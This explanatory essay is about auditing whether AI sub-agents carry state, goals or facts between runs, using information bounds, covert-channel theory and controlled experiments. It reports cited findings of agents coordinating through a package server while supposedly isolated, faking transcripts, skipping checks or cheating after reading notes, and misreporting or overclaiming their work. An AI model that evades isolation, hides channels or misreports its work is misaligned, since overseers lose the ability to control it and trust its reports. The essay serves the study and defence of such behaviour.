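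| What lasts | Most it can hold | Usual lifetime | Later runs that can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 500-token report | About 8,300 bits | Until the parent's conversation ends or compaction drops it | Forks, and sub-agents to which the parent passes it on |
| 25 KB of notes, the most that loads from MEMORY.md | About 200,000 bits | Until someone rewrites them | Sub-agents with the same name |
| A 160,000-token transcript | About 2.7 million bits | 30 days | A resumed run, or an agent that opens the file |

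The transcript can hold 320 times as much as the report. If Thursday's reviewer has only the report, it can't in general recall all of a long run word for word. There are far more possible transcripts than reports, so many transcripts must share the same report, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the report which of them was Monday's.

A transcript rarely contains as much information as it could. Much of the reviewer's transcript is text from project files. If those files haven't changed, Thursday's reviewer can read them again, so that text needs no carrier. The model could also predict many of the remaining tokens from the ones before. The comparison should therefore count only the uncertainty that remains in the transcript for someone who knows the shared causes. If that is only 1 bit per token, the transcript still contains 160,000 bits of its own, about 19 times the most that the report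 could hold.

Random data show the limit most clearly. Suppose a testing sub-agent draws 2,000 random 32-bit numbers as test inputs, 64,000 bits in all. A 500-token report can hold at most 259 of them. If a later sub-agent given only that report lists all 2,000 correctly, the numbers must have reached it some other way, and the investigator should look for another carrier.

But if a program generated all 2,000 from a 32-bit seed, the report needs to include only the seed, which has ten digits at most. A later sub-agent that knows the program can regenerate the whole list from it. The amount of information the report must hold depends on how many different lists were possible, not on how long the list is.

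A goal can be stored in very few bits. "Get the sorting code rewritten before the next release" is about ten tokens, or at most 166 bits, which is 2% of the report's capacity. If the two runs share a numbered list of a thousand possible goals, 10 bits are enough to pick one. Counting bits will therefore almost never rule out the claim that a goal, a preference or a single fact persisted. An investigator who doubts such a claim has to look at lifetimes and readers, or at what the later run did.

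### How a few bits can call up elaborate behaviour

A sub-agent that reads those ten tokens might spend a day on the sorting code, writing a plan, a new algorithm and a long defence of both. At most 166 bits of the information in that work came from the earlier run. The model could already program and argue, and the project supplied the details. The tokens only selected one of the many things the sub-agent could have done.

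With 10 bits, an earlier run can choose among $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ behaviours, each as elaborate as the model and its tools allow. The inequality limits how many ways Monday's run could have steered Thursday's, but not how much work Thursday's run does as a result.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) gives an extreme example from training. It introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter with as few as one trainable parameter. Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. That is about as much information as 13 tokens can hold, which is too little to teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

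The 13 numbers are also useless without the frozen weights and fixed matrices that TinyLoRA combines them with. In the notation above, the weights and matrices belong in $C$, and the 208 bits measure only what training added.

(The size of the gain depends on the baseline. A second comparison in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%. Its average over six mathematics tests, several of them much harder, still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%.)

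The training method also mattered. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, while a model trained to imitate worked answers reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a right-or-wrong score gives at most one useful bit per attempt, whereas a model that imitates an answer cannot separate the answer's useful features from its incidental ones and has to use capacity on both.

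A similar mistake is easy to make with notes, which can get credit for knowledge the model already had. Suppose Thursday's reviewer reads "be strict about input validation" and writes ten pages on attacks that the programmer had never heard of. The note may be why it wrote about attacks at all, but its knowledge of them came from training. Monday's reviewer may have passed on a goal, but it didn't pass on that expertise.

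### Is the list complete?

The completeness premise is the most likely to fail, as designers of secure computers have known for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson starts from the requirement that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it can't preserve information within itself from one call to the next. People mean roughly this when they call a sub-agent stateless, and most of the paper explains why it isn't enough.

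The program could write the data to a permanent file for its owner to collect, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before the run ends, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. Even permission to read may be enough on a system that prevents one program from writing a file while another has it open for reading, because the owner can try to open the file for writing and learn from the refusal that the program is reading it. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which would signal to anyone who notices the machine slowing down.

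Lampson writes that the number of such channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". Confining a program requires listing and blocking every one, but Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. A clear recent example of such a channel is the package server that, according to METR, OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

Ordinary coding sessions have smaller gaps of the same kind. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent may ask for permission to run a command, and the user may approve it for the rest of the session. Claude Code applies that approval to the whole session, so a later sub-agent can run the command without asking. The approval persists as a setting in the harness, though the later sub-agent may appear to have remembered it. A list of only notes, files and transcripts would omit this setting.

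An account's usage limit works a little like Lampson's bill. If earlier sub-agents used up the allowance, a later run can end with an error before it finishes its review. By the counterfactual test, the earlier runs carried state forward, but only as a token count, which fits in 30 bits for totals up to a billion.

Another of Lampson's rules is that if a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. The same applies when a sub-agent can start others. A programmer can give a sub-agent the tool for starting others and add a list in brackets of the types it may start, but Claude Code ignores that list in a sub-agent's definition. So even if the reviewer's list names only read-only helpers, the reviewer might start a sub-agent that can edit files, and the list of places has to include whatever that sub-agent could change.

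State can also persist in people. A programmer who read Monday's report may remember it on Thursday and word the new request differently. Programmers can remember a finding for years, but no inventory of the software would include their memory.

An investigator who can't be sure of the list can still draw a weaker conclusion: either the claim is false or the state passed through a place that isn't on the list. If $U$ is the content of everything left out, the limit becomes

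$$I(A;Y \mid C) \le H(S) + H(U)$$

Suppose the investigator can show that the places left out hold at most 1,000 bits. Those places and a 500-token report can then carry at most 9,300 bits together, so the later run still can't have learned 64,000 bits of random test inputs from them. But a goal can easily fit in 1,000 bits. Lampson similarly suggested that designers could limit the capacity of a covert channel if closing it would take too many resources and the customer can accept a small leak.

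Limiting the places a sub-agent can change also helps, because a shorter list is more reasonable to trust. A run in a fresh container, with no network and a disk that the harness erases afterwards, leaves little besides its report, its transcript and the provider's records.

### Objections to the other premises

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, defines agents so that they have no inner state outside the model's weights and input. In its formal model, an agent's next operation depends only on its interaction history, what it can currently see and random draws. Any "internal state" is shorthand for that history, so two runs with the same history are in the same state.

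This modelling convention makes theorems possible but doesn't prove anything about a particular server. For ordinary models, the evidence comes from their equations and from the experiments that deleted and recomputed key-value caches. The premise lists a loaded cache separately because a system may keep cache entries computed from text it has since deleted.

The harness also complicates the premise. It can stop a run at a turn limit, and that stop isn't a token. If the chosen model is unavailable, it can also switch the sub-agent partway through to a fallback model with different weights. An investigator therefore has to include the harness's actions in what a run depends on, and check which model produced each part of the report.

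If the list of inputs is complete, it follows almost directly that an earlier run must change one of them to affect a later one, but "change" must include leaving something out. If a reviewer writes a note whenever it finds a bug, then an empty notes file on Thursday suggests that Monday's review found nothing. The calculation already allows for this, because an empty file is one of the possible contents of $S$.

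Lifetimes are less fixed than they look in a table, because information can be copied from one place to another. The main agent could copy a finding from its context into its notes on Monday evening, and a later agent could copy it into the code. The finding would then outlast both the conversation and the notes. Repeated copying can extend a route indefinitely, but a later copy cannot restore information that an earlier one lost. An investigator therefore needs to know the lifetime of the whole route, not just of the first place on it.

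A place can also contain something that no human reader would recognise. In *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) use the term "implicit memory" for hidden state that a model's ordinary outputs carry into a later interaction. They don't claim that today's models do this spontaneously. Such content still needs a place to last and a route back into a model's input. The bit counts already cover it, since 500 tokens can carry at most 8,300 bits, whatever the tokens mean. But a report may carry information about sorting even if an investigator who reads it sees none.

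### Proving that nothing gets through

In some systems, we can prove that the limit is zero. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for this purpose. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Their definition is a deletion test. Let $w$ be the sequence of all the commands that users give a system, and let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands of group $G$. Write $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ for what user $u$ sees at the end. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every possible sequence,

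$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(P_G(w))$$

Suppose the commands that create, write, modify and delete a file don't interfere with $u$. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to $u$ that it doesn't exist, even after someone else has created it.

If $G$ is Monday's run and $u$ is Thursday's, the definition becomes a strict form of the counterfactual test. Thursday's run must come out the same as if Monday's had never happened, and this must hold for every possible sequence of commands, whereas the counterfactual test concerned one pair of runs.

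Goguen and Meseguer don't assume that interference passes along a chain. Monday's reviewer may affect the parent, and the parent may affect Thursday's reviewer, without Monday's reviewer affecting Thursday's. This would happen if the parent used Monday's report only to decide what to tell the programmer. A diagram with arrows from each agent to the next would suggest that Monday's reviewer affected Thursday's, which may not have happened.

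Their definition compares exact outputs, which suits a deterministic machine but not a model that picks tokens at random. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends the idea to agents by requiring that the probabilities stay the same. It defines a small programming language for agents, in which a tool can check labels on data before it acts. The computer-checked proof of noninterference applies to the interpreter that calls the language model, so it covers every agent written in that language. The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", which means someone could still learn a little from whether a program finishes.

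Even a flawless proof of this kind can miss a channel that the system's design leaves out. Goguen and Meseguer assume that one function describes everything a user learns from the system. They acknowledge that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but don't attempt to describe those. They also point out that someone has to verify that the code matches the design.

### Possible and actual transfer

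The bit counts are upper limits, and the amount of information that gets through can be far smaller. Suppose that, given the code, Monday's reviewer could have written only two reports, one fixed text saying "no bugs" with probability 0.9 and another describing a bug with probability 0.1. The entropy is then 0.47 bits regardless of how long the two texts are, although a 500-token report has room for 8,300 bits.

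*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind in weights. Its method writes new facts into a compressed model by moving each weight slightly within the range that rounds to the same stored value. The data-processing bound used to estimate how much the model would absorb was loose by five orders of magnitude. In one series of tests, the facts took up only about 1% of the available room, and the difficulty of training limited learning.

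He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, measured how much information text summaries pass on. A smaller model summarised a document with a question in mind, and another model answered the question from the summary alone, much as a parent agent relies on a sub-agent's report. Summaries by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were 4.6 times shorter than those by a 1.5-billion-parameter one but carried 5.5 times as much mutual information per token, so a longer report is not necessarily more informative.

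Their measurements aren't comparable to the 8,300 bits above, because they mainly reflect how well a summary identifies its source, and much less how much of the source it preserves. The method compares how likely a summary is given its own document with how likely it is on average across a sample of documents. With 20 documents, the result can't exceed $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, even if the summary contains thousands of bits of detail.

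The same study divided the summarising models' errors into three kinds: the summary contained a wrong answer (36.3%), contained no answer (33.3%), or left out details that the answer required (30.4%). A few more words would often have been enough to include the missing information. So even if an investigator shows that Monday's report had room for the sorting suspicion, the report may still have left it out.

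A small amount of mutual information can still reflect a large effect. Suppose a review has one chance in a thousand of finding a flaw so serious that every later sub-agent drops its work to fix it. Whether Monday's review found such a flaw accounts for only about 0.01 bits on average, but if it did, Thursday's run will be completely different.

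## How to test a claim that a sub-agent persisted

A programmer who says that the reviewer "remembered" Monday's bug can test this by repeating Thursday's review with parts of its past removed. The test has four steps:

1. Write down who supposedly persisted and what they kept.
2. List every place that the first run could have written to and the second could have read.
3. Remove or swap the contents of one place at a time, repeating the second run each time.
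4. Repeat the second run with and without the first run having happened.

The first step needs a claim that an experiment could contradict, such as "Thursday's run of code-reviewer warned about page counts because Monday's run had found the bug". This claim specifies two runs and one behaviour, whereas "The reviewer remembered" is too vague to test.

### Listing the places

Documentation covers the official places, such as notes directories and transcripts. The next step is to check what each tool is permitted to change, because labels can mislead. Anthropic gives an example sub-agent called "safe-researcher" and describes it as unable to write files. But its tools include Bash, which runs shell commands that can create files unless a permission rule blocks them. In another example, a script checks each of the sub-agent's Bash commands and blocks any that would change a database. Programmers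 can also set scripts to run whenever a sub-agent starts or stops. These scripts run outside the sub-agent, so its list of tools doesn't show what they can write.

Monitoring a sub-agent's activity can reveal places to store state that neither documentation nor permissions suggest. An investigator can compare the disk before and after the first run and log the run's network requests. The agent's transcript also helps, but it isn't proof. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the message-board incident, though only on a small scale. The network log should therefore come from a machine that the agent can't reach.

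If a system reuses cached activations, even an accurate transcript can be incomplete. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations during the first turn of a conversation and stopped before the second. The transcript up to that point was the same with or without this change, but under some prompts the model's later answers contained information about which concept the researchers had added.

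### Removing and swapping

Removing a notes directory also shortens the prompt, which might change a review by itself. A better test is to replace the notes with ones of similar length from a review that found something else.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a control of this kind. The researchers took conversations in which a model had adopted a false answer under pressure, then told the model to answer from its own knowledge. They did this with the full history, with a neutral exchange in its place, and with no history. One model repeated the false answer in 17 of 46 cases with the full history and in none of 46 in the other two conditions, so the content of the history caused the false answers, not the mere presence of an earlier conversation. A second model gave 4 false answers in 34 cases with the full history and none with the neutral exchange. It gave 30 correct answers with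 the full history and 33 with the neutral exchange, a difference that could easily have been chance.

If Monday's finding is in both the notes and a code comment, deleting it from only one may not change the sub-agent's behavior. The investigator should therefore also clear every listed place at once, then restore them one by one.

### With and without the first run

The last step can catch places that are missing from the list. The investigator makes two copies of the machine as it was before Monday's review. The agent does Monday's review on one copy and an unrelated task on the other. The investigator then clears every listed place on both copies and runs Thursday's review on each. If the results differ, something outside the list carried state.

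Restoring a machine doesn't restore servers elsewhere. If Monday's reviewer left a file on a package server, the supposedly untouched copy could download it. It is safer to finish the runs without a first review before starting the others, or to give the two groups separate accounts and servers.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether harmless requests could make agents less careful later. In the first session, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore. In a fresh session, the agent was then given a simulated high-stakes task with either no memory, the raw transcript, or a note the agent had written. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in under 1% of episodes. They skipped it in 35 to 81% of episodes with notes, depending on the model and type of task, and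 in 10 to 60% with transcripts.

When a first session produced no note, the researchers assigned it the no-memory rate. Excluding those sessions would have overstated the first session's effect, because only the agents that chose to save something would have remained.

### Random markers for facts

The most convincing test of whether a fact carried over from one run to the next uses a random marker. The experimenter puts a random six-digit number where the first run will find it, removes the original, and checks whether the second run can produce it. A guess would be right one time in a million, so even one correct answer is strong evidence that the number reached the second run. Searching the disk for the number can then show where it was stored.

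The experimenter should draw the number at random instead of letting the model choose, because models pick some numbers more often than others. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about one number in each conversation. When they asked a 2024 version of GPT-4o whether its number was seven, the answer was yes 60.5% of the time. Two runs that each picked a number could easily match without any information passing between them.

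A failure to produce the marker is weaker evidence, since the agent may have had no reason to save a meaningless number during the first run. Presenting the number as an error code beside the faulty line gives the agent more reason to save it. The experimenter could also tell the agent to save it, but that tests whether a route works, not whether the agent uses it in ordinary work.

It helps to give each first run a different number. If each later run produces the number from its own first run, a leak that reached every later run is an unlikely explanation. A match can show that the notes could have carried a goal, but it can't show that a goal persisted.

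### Baselines for goals

A claimed goal needs a baseline, because different runs of the same model often arrive at the same goal independently. Suppose an investigator plants the goal of rewriting the sorting code in 50 first runs and gives another 50 a neutral task. One later run follows each. The goal appears in 18 of the 50 later runs that follow a seeded run, or 36%, and in 16 of the 50 that follow a neutral one, or 32%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this difference, is

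$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{50} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{50}} \approx 0.095$$

The difference is 4 points with a standard error of about 9.5, so the result doesn't show transfer. Without the neutral runs, 18 out of 50 might have looked like evidence that the goal survived more than a third of the time. The result doesn't rule out transfer either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +23 points. Detecting a true 4-point difference with 80% probability would take about 2,200 runs in each group, while a 20-point difference would take only about 90.

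Each seeded run needs its own first run. If all 50 seeded runs read the same note, the experiment measures the effect of that one note and gives little evidence about what first runs usually pass on.

Liang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a variant where the user said "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore. A judge model classed 77 to 99% of the resulting notes as standing goals, depending on which model wrote them. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the original task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking the user in 51% of episodes on one set of high-stakes tasks and 57% on another. The goal came from the user's request, but the agent's note made it apply to later tasks.

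The baseline also matters when an effect is real. In another of their experiments, giving Opus 4.8 notes from legitimate repairs to outdated tests raised its rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%. Given the 29% baseline, about two in five of the runs that cheated with the notes would be expected to cheat without them.

Reading the notes doesn't replace running the test. Liang and colleagues had 599 notes rated for how far they broadened the user's instruction, and the ratings didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

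It also makes sense to choose tasks that a fresh agent can't do. When He and colleagues built MemoryArena's web-search tasks, they started with 830 questions and first removed those that an agent could answer in a single interaction. After further checks, 221 remained.

### First audit: the reviewer with memory on

Suppose the reviewer's definition file contains "memory: project", and Thursday's report includes a warning about page counts. The claim to test is that Thursday's run produced the warning because Monday's run had found the bug.

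Turning memory on also gives the reviewer the Write and Edit tools. Anthropic says these are for managing the notes but doesn't mention restricting them to the notes directory. The list of places where state could persist should therefore include the project's files, unless a permission rule protects them.

| Place | How Monday's finding could have got there | How to take it out of the test |
|---|---|---|
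| Notes directory | The reviewer saved a note | Swap in notes from another review |
| Project files | The reviewer or another agent edited them | Restore Monday morning's copy |
| Parent's context and notes | The parent received the report | Use a new session and a fixed task message |
| Session's scratchpad folder | An agent saved a temporary file | Delete the folder |
| Saved transcript | The harness recorded the run | Move the file to another machine |
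| The programmer | The programmer read the report | Have a script send Thursday's request |

The prompt cache has expired by Thursday, and the investigator can check that both runs used the same model version. The fixed task message blocks any transfer through the parent, so it is suitable only for testing the other places. A test that includes the parent route has to let the parent write its own message.

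Claude Code's purge command doesn't clear all of these places. Anthropic says the command deletes a project's transcripts and the main agent's automatic notes but leaves the scratchpad folder. Anthropic doesn't list sub-agents' notes among the items deleted.

Suppose Thursday's reviewer gives the warning in 46 of 50 runs with Monday's notes and in 40 of 50 with swapped ones. The difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 6.8, which is suggestive but not convincing. The bug is still in the code and the reviewer usually finds it unaided, so Monday's notes can't raise the warning rate much.

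A marker gives a clearer result. Before a new set of Monday reviews, the experimenter adds a comment with a random error code beside the faulty line, then removes the comment before Thursday. Suppose 20 of 50 Thursday reports include the code when the reviewer has Monday's notes, and none do when the notes are removed. When the experimenter swaps in notes containing another code, some reports include that code instead. The programmer can then conclude that Thursday's run used information from notes left by Monday's run. These results don't show that the notes caused the warning about page counts, because the reviewer gives that warning 80% of the time without them.

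### Second audit: a read-only explorer

Suppose on Monday the parent starts Claude Code's Explore sub-agent to find out where a project handles dates. Explore reads twelve files and names three in its report. On Thursday, a new Explore run gets a similar request and first opens the most important of the three. Somebody says Explore "kept its map of the project".

Suppose the Explore sub-agent finds a file on Monday and seems to remember it on Thursday. The built-in version of Explore has no notes directory, and Anthropic denies it the Write and Edit tools. However, its report goes into the parent's context, and the harness saves its transcript. If Thursday's task message names the file, the parent may have passed on Monday's finding. The investigator should also check the disk for other changes, because even a search can leave a cache file.

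A later agent could also open Monday's transcript, even if the parent can't resume the run that produced it. Claude Code keeps sub-agent transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory. They include everything that passed through a tool, so Monday's transcript would contain the text that Explore read from all twelve files. Anthropic says operating-system file permissions are the only protection for stored transcripts, so an agent running under the same user account could read the file if the harness's permission rules allowed it.

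Thursday's explorer normally has little reason to open the transcript. The file is outside the project, so an ordinary search of the project's files wouldn't find it. The investigator can search Thursday's own transcript for a tool call that opened the file, and check whether the parent or another agent opened it before the parent wrote the task message. To rule out this route in future tests, the programmer can set Claude Code not to write transcripts, then confirm that no file appears.

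Suppose Thursday's explorer opens the important file first in 44 of 50 runs after a Monday exploration, and in 45 of 50 runs on machines with no earlier exploration. This result shows no sign of transfer, and it is unlikely that Monday's run raised the rate by much more than 10 percentage points. The explorers probably chose the same file because they had the same model, code and request. The investigator can reasonably conclude that any effect of Monday's run was too small for this test to detect, but not that nothing from the run survived, because its transcript still exists.

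### Common claims

| Claim | What it needs | Check | Strongest conclusion if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It remembers me" | Notes or saved conversations that reach the new context | Read what the service stored, then repeat the question without it | The service stored this information and used it in the answer |
| "It kept a hidden goal after closing" | A note, file, message or change to the weights that affects a later run | Compare later runs after seeded and neutral first runs, then remove the suspected place | Something the first run left made later runs pursue the goal more often |
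| "It lived through both tasks" | A transcript that the harness loads into the second run | Check the agent's ID and whether the history loaded | The second run continued from the first run's record |
| "It learned from its mistake" | Notes, an edited procedure or further training | Repeat the task without the notes, or with the older weights | The earlier mistake led to a change that improved later runs |
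| "Those two agents must have been in touch" | A place that one could write to and the other could read | Give one agent a random marker and see whether the other produces it | Information passed from one to the other |
| "It's stateless, so nothing carried over" | No working route through any place | Plant a marker and compare runs with and without the first run | Any effect was smaller than the test could detect |

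A successful check for a hidden goal shows that the first run affected what the second did, which matters if the goal is harmful. But none of these checks can show that a sub-agent had a goal, or anything else, between the two runs, when no model was running for it.

### What agents say about their own past

Models often confirm memories of things that never happened, so asking an agent whether it remembers is the easiest check but an unreliable one. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking about plausible but invented memories and scored how well they resisted, with 100 meaning complete resistance. GPT-4o mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with four different ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without one, so a model can agree that it remembers something even when it has no stored memories.

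The thinking-of-a-number experiment also tests claims about hidden state. A model that had settled on one number would say yes to that number and no to the rest, so the rates of "yes" for all ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always said no. The same version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to 1, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3. These models are older, but the method would work equally well on a sub-agent that says it is keeping a secret plan.

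Models also make up a past for themselves. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) found that models invented personal details, such as pets or a working-class childhood, on about 40% of turns when the conversation invited them to share something in return. A single instruction removed the effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model remembers what it intended to say. The researchers put a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model typically correctly said no. When they added the concept behind the word to the model's earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word, so its answer depended on something in its earlier processing. In the examples shown, however, it invented a reason for using the word.

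Agents report unreliably even on work they have just done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the transcripts, including the files their sub-agents had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which no agent had read any distinctive line. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. These agents had a record of their tool calls, whereas a new sub-agent asked about last week's run usually has no record of it.

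Most false reports exaggerate success rather than invent events. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts 235 cases of overstated success, 69.3% of its total, and only 13 in which the report was wrong about whether or when an action happened or what it changed. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report drifted back towards the plan.

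False recollections can also persist in notes. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. In 16 simulated household tasks where GPT-3.5 Turbo kept writing nearly the same reflection, none of its 121 reflections named the right object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave. The notes carried state from one attempt to the next even though their account of the task was wrong. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object.

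An agent can also fail to report that state was saved. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* describes asking Claude Code many times about keeping a transcript without it ever disclosing that the harness was already saving one. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason not to accept an agent's statement that nothing was saved.

An agent's account is most useful for suggesting where to look. If the agent says it remembers a bug from its notes, the investigator can open the notes. ChatGPT users can check their stored memories in the same way. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an average of 84% of memory entries directly overlapped with text the user had written. If a sub-agent gives the correct random marker, it has provided strong evidence of persistence, whatever it says about remembering.

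If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the investigator should also ask the agent about events that never happened. Suppose the agent says yes to 80% of real events and 60% of invented ones. If the investigator initially thought a claim was 50% likely, a "yes" should raise that only to 57%. Papadopoulos and colleagues considered questioning agents to find out whether they had adopted an idea, but found this method noisy.

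### Missing a carrier and mistaking likeness for transfer

An investigator can overlook a place that carried state, or mistake similarity between two runs for a transfer of state. The attack on Hugging Face shows how serious the first mistake can be, since supposedly isolated agents organised it on a message board. A hidden channel can also make the statistics unreliable, because later runs that share it are not independent.

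Mistaking similar behavior for carried-over state leads people to fix the wrong thing. Dixit and colleagues' agents kept failing while reading false notes, so the notes seemed an obvious cause in all 16 tasks. When the researchers wiped the notes before every attempt, the agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken seven and eight attempts before. It still had not solved the other 14 after ten attempts, so deleting the notes did not fix most of the failures.

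Testing more places reduces the risk of missing one that carries state, but it also raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. With 20 places and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, an average of one would seem to matter even if none did. The investigator should therefore retest any place that seems to matter, using new runs.

Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on the decision. An investigator should have a clear difference from the baseline before telling people that a sub-agent kept a goal. For someone who has to keep risky agents apart, missing a real case is usually worse, and a clean test provides limited reassurance. If none of 50 later runs produces the marker, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 in 1,000 agents.
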